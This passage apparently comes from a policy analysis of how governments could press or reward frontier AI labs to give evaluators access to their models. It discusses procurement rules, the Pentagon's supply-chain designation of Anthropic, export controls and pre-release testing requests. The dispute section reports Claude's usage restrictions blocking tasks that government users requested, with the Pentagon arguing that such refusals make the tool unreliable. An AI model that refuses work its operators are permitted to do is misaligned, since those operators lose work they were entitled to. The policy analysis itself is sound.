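The agreement alone would probably cover the cost of engineers' time and custom versions of a model, but it might not cover a week's delay to an important launch. The larger figure would cover almost anything, but it comes from a company's own estimate in a lawsuit. It also reflects a ban that frightened business partners as well as ending government sales, so an ordinary testing condition would put less at risk.

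A procurement condition has no effect on a lab that sells little to the government, and it could also overload the evaluator. If every federal purchase of an AI model needed CAISI's confirmation, agencies would press its staff of fewer than 30 to approve the models they wanted to use.

### What federal buyers already require

The Pentagon already tests the AI models it buys. Each time Anthropic supplies a new Claude model, the Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the model test it before approving it for use. Anthropic does not supervise these tests and cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, whereas AISI had to negotiate for comparable privacy.

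However, these tests have a different purpose from an evaluator's. The testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and people. They test what the military will use, which is often Claude Gov, a line of models for national security customers. A good result is little evidence about the public version of Claude, and no evidence about models that Anthropic never sells. A condition meant to help evaluators would have to cover all of a company's frontier models, not just the ones an agency buys.

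Suppliers also have to meet security requirements. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work, and Claude needed a separate federal authorization for cloud services.

Newer rules cover how agencies may use a model and what opinions it expresses. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision. The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for much of the government, issued an AI clause for new contracts on 1 October, before formal rulemaking (Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on 19 October with some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

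Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that criticized the draft GSA AI clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the "unbiased AI principles" among their complaints. Those principles come from a July 2025 executive order, which told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

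No public evidence suggests that any federal purchasing rule requires a lab to cooperate with CAISI, let alone with AISI. The White House still calls testing voluntary, which suggests that labs don't need it to sell to the government. In Britain, the department that runs AISI also has an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, which could naturally include a testing condition.

### The plan to make the Pentagon the tester

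In May 2026 the White House considered something close to a procurement condition. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director was discussing a framework that would have required the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use. Two sources described the plan as fairly far along, while a White House official dismissed talk of possible executive orders as speculation.

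President Trump's order of 2 June set up the voluntary framework instead, and the purchasing plan does not appear to have taken effect.

Including state and local governments would have greatly increased the sales at stake. The federal government cannot simply tell a state what to buy, so it would probably have had to attach the condition to federal grants. The choice of tester was a bigger problem, because the Pentagon is a large customer with its own views about what a model should do, and it might treat a refusal that protects the public as a defect. It was already fighting Anthropic over such restrictions.

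### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans.

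Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February 2026 and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would cut it off from other agencies and military contractors and declare it a supply chain risk, which allows the department to exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

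Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar agencies up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Axios pointed out in *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) that this ban, read literally, would have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it needs to survive. The formal designation followed in early March. Contracting specialists told Bloomberg Government for *Anthropic at Risk of Huawei-Like Ban After Pentagon Punishment* (2026) that no American company had ever received one.

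The Defense Department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. The second ruling is the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). "Department of War" is the administration's name for the Defense Department.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the statute covers | Sabotage by "an adversary" | Sabotage or manipulation by "any person" |
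| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Fairness of the process | No chance to respond beforehand | Prompt notice and a fair chance to respond |
| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |

The different definitions explain part of the disagreement, since an American supplier fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary." But the judges also read the government's motives differently, which the definitions don't explain.

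The Pentagon's best argument was that a military cannot depend on a tool if the maker decides what it will do. Claude's restrictions had more than once kept it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed using Claude in a military operation overseas. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought these episodes gave the Pentagon good reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed.

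Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It also gave the California court evidence that it could not change or shut down a model already running on Pentagon systems, and the government did not rebut that evidence. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

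The Pentagon was entitled to buy from someone else, and even the California judge, Rita Lin, agreed. The claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own product is much weaker. In February, Hegseth had considered using a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, a day after the Pentagon completed the designation, one of Hegseth's under secretaries emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

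For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Lin ruled against the broader measures, including the order to all agencies and the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

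### What the dispute means for procurement conditions

The rulings are mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to make testing a condition of sale. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and the D.C. Circuit treated a supplier's refusal of an essential contract term as a good reason to exclude it. Either court's reasoning would probably allow a testing requirement that appeared in every contract from the start. A ban on one company's trade with third parties, announced by a minister on social media, is much harder to defend.

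The dispute also showed how hard it is for a government to stop buying a product it needs. On 5 March the Pentagon told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to the Northern District of California's ruling. That deadline fell at the start of September, but later that month the Pentagon still expected to need until October to move the last classified work off those products (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

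Other agencies soon wanted Anthropic back. Lin's order of 26 March suspended the government's measures. It may have slowed the Pentagon's move, and it allowed other agencies to use Claude again but did not require them to. Within weeks, news reports described the NSA and NASA deploying Mythos. By May the White House was writing guidance to help agencies get around the designation, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. A lab with the best model for finding software flaws can reasonably doubt that a government will refuse to buy it for long. A threat to delay the purchase by three months, until the lab has completed its tests, would be more believable.

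None of this pressure was meant to secure better testing, and some of it probably hindered testing. In early March the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its classifier for nuclear misuse, paused work that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders. It is unclear whether the classifier was part of that work. Offices in the Commerce Department, which houses the testing center, also removed Claude from their systems.

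### The restrictions of June 2026

Export controls gave the government a faster way to act. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order on voluntary testing, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both offline for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reported that the company did not think the government's security concern justified the ban.

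More than 100 cybersecurity experts asked the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the order deprived defenders of a useful tool while China's models were only months behind. They also called for an open, scientific process for judging such risks. Some signatories came from companies with an interest in the outcome, including Nvidia, but the request for a clear process was reasonable because the government had just promised one and then imposed the controls before setting it up.

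Two weeks later the government let more than 100 "trusted" American companies and institutions use Mythos 5, according to a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The same day, OpenAI said it would delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and start with a small group of vetted partners.

Two White House offices, those of the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the government had asked an American lab to restrict a model before launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred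 long term model" for releases, but the company complied and launched GPT-5.6 publicly on 9 July.

For about two weeks, the government had something close to compulsory testing before release, without a law. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two products overnight, but that was probably not its only reason to comply, because a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the controls. In May, people at the leading labs had already told Axios that they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps." In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described another motive, with technology companies offering safety ideas to keep federal contracts flowing.

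In July the White House reportedly went further and required Anthropic and OpenAI to get government approval for the lists of partners who receive their hacking models early. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* attributed this to a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. The approvals were to run through Gold Eagle, a new federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary. This does not quite contradict the report, which concerned lists of partners rather than releases. In September the White House asked labs to hold models back from AISI, which also suggests that officials wanted a say over who saw a model first.

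### Power that the evaluator does not control

In each of these cases, American officials put far more pressure on a lab than a testing center could, mainly for purposes other than better testing.

| Pressure | Who applied it | What they wanted | Known role of the US testing center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain designation | The Pentagon and the president | Use of Claude for any lawful purpose | None |
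| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | To keep the models from foreign nationals | It seems to have tested an Anthropic model days earlier, with little influence on the decision |
| GPT-5.6 request | Two White House offices | A small first release while officials tested the model | Unclear |
| Approval of partner lists | The White House, reportedly | Control over early users | None |

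Some of these aims are legitimate. Keeping a powerful hacking model from foreign spies is a security goal, and the GPT-5.6 request did give officials time to run tests. But a government can use the same tools to pursue a president's quarrel with a company, or to give domestic firms a head start over foreign ones.

Large threats also do little for an evaluator if the lab expects them to be carried out whether or not it grants access. In the worked example, the lab gives more access because refusing brings a 10 percent chance of a mandate and agreeing brings none. If the chance were 10 percent either way, refusing would not make a mandate more likely, and access would fall from 0.42 to 0.27, the same as with no threat.

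In June, the Commerce Department took Anthropic's model off the market even though the company had apparently let the center test it. Anthropic could conclude that cooperating with evaluators does not prevent restrictions. If labs come to believe that test results help officials decide which products to restrict, they might even see cooperation as more dangerous than refusal. Linthicum, an analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), expected sudden orders of this kind to have a "chilling effect" on research and to make OpenAI hesitate before its next launch.

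### Offers in return for testing

A government can also reward labs that give access. In the bargaining model, a reward works as well as a threat of the same size, and it is less likely to antagonize the lab. But it is hard to find a reward that a very rich company wants and an evaluator's government can afford.

Access to public computing is a weak incentive for the leading labs. Britain's public computing facilities are worth about as much as Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in six weeks. Spare time on them might attract a start-up or a university, but it would not sway a company that already rents whole data centers.

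Classified knowledge is more promising because a lab cannot buy it anywhere. The government could tell a lab which weapons questions its model must never answer, or how foreign spies have tried to steal its weights. Sharing this knowledge costs the state little money and is most useful alongside testing, since the same specialists can check whether a new safeguard works. But only people with security clearances could receive it, and vetting a new supplier can be slow, as it was for Anthropic, whose vetting took 18 months. Officials would also have to stop labs from using the material to train models they sell to the public.

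Relief from state laws could be worth much more. A lab that gave CAISI full access might, for example, be exempt from separate duties in California and New York. The fines in California's law are small for a large lab, so the main benefit would be protection from stricter laws that other states might pass. Congress would almost certainly have to grant this relief, since neither CAISI nor the president can cancel a state law.

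The public could easily lose if Congress canceled state AI laws in return for labs' promise to allow federal testing. California requires large labs to send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally, while the known federal agreements contain no such duty. If the cancellation were permanent, labs would also have little reason to keep their promise. Any relief from state law should therefore lapse for a lab that stops giving access, and it should cover only duties that federal testing replaces.

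After June, labs may value predictability most. Altman had told employees that he wanted a "more sustainable approach for future releases." The government could promise that if a lab submits a model 30 days before launch, officials will raise any objections within that time and restrict the model later only if they learn something new. This would cost almost nothing, and the deadline would give officials a reason to test promptly. But CAISSI cannot make this promise, because it has no authority over export controls or the White House's requests. A lab would have to believe that the officials who do have that authority would keep the promise, even during a public argument with the company.
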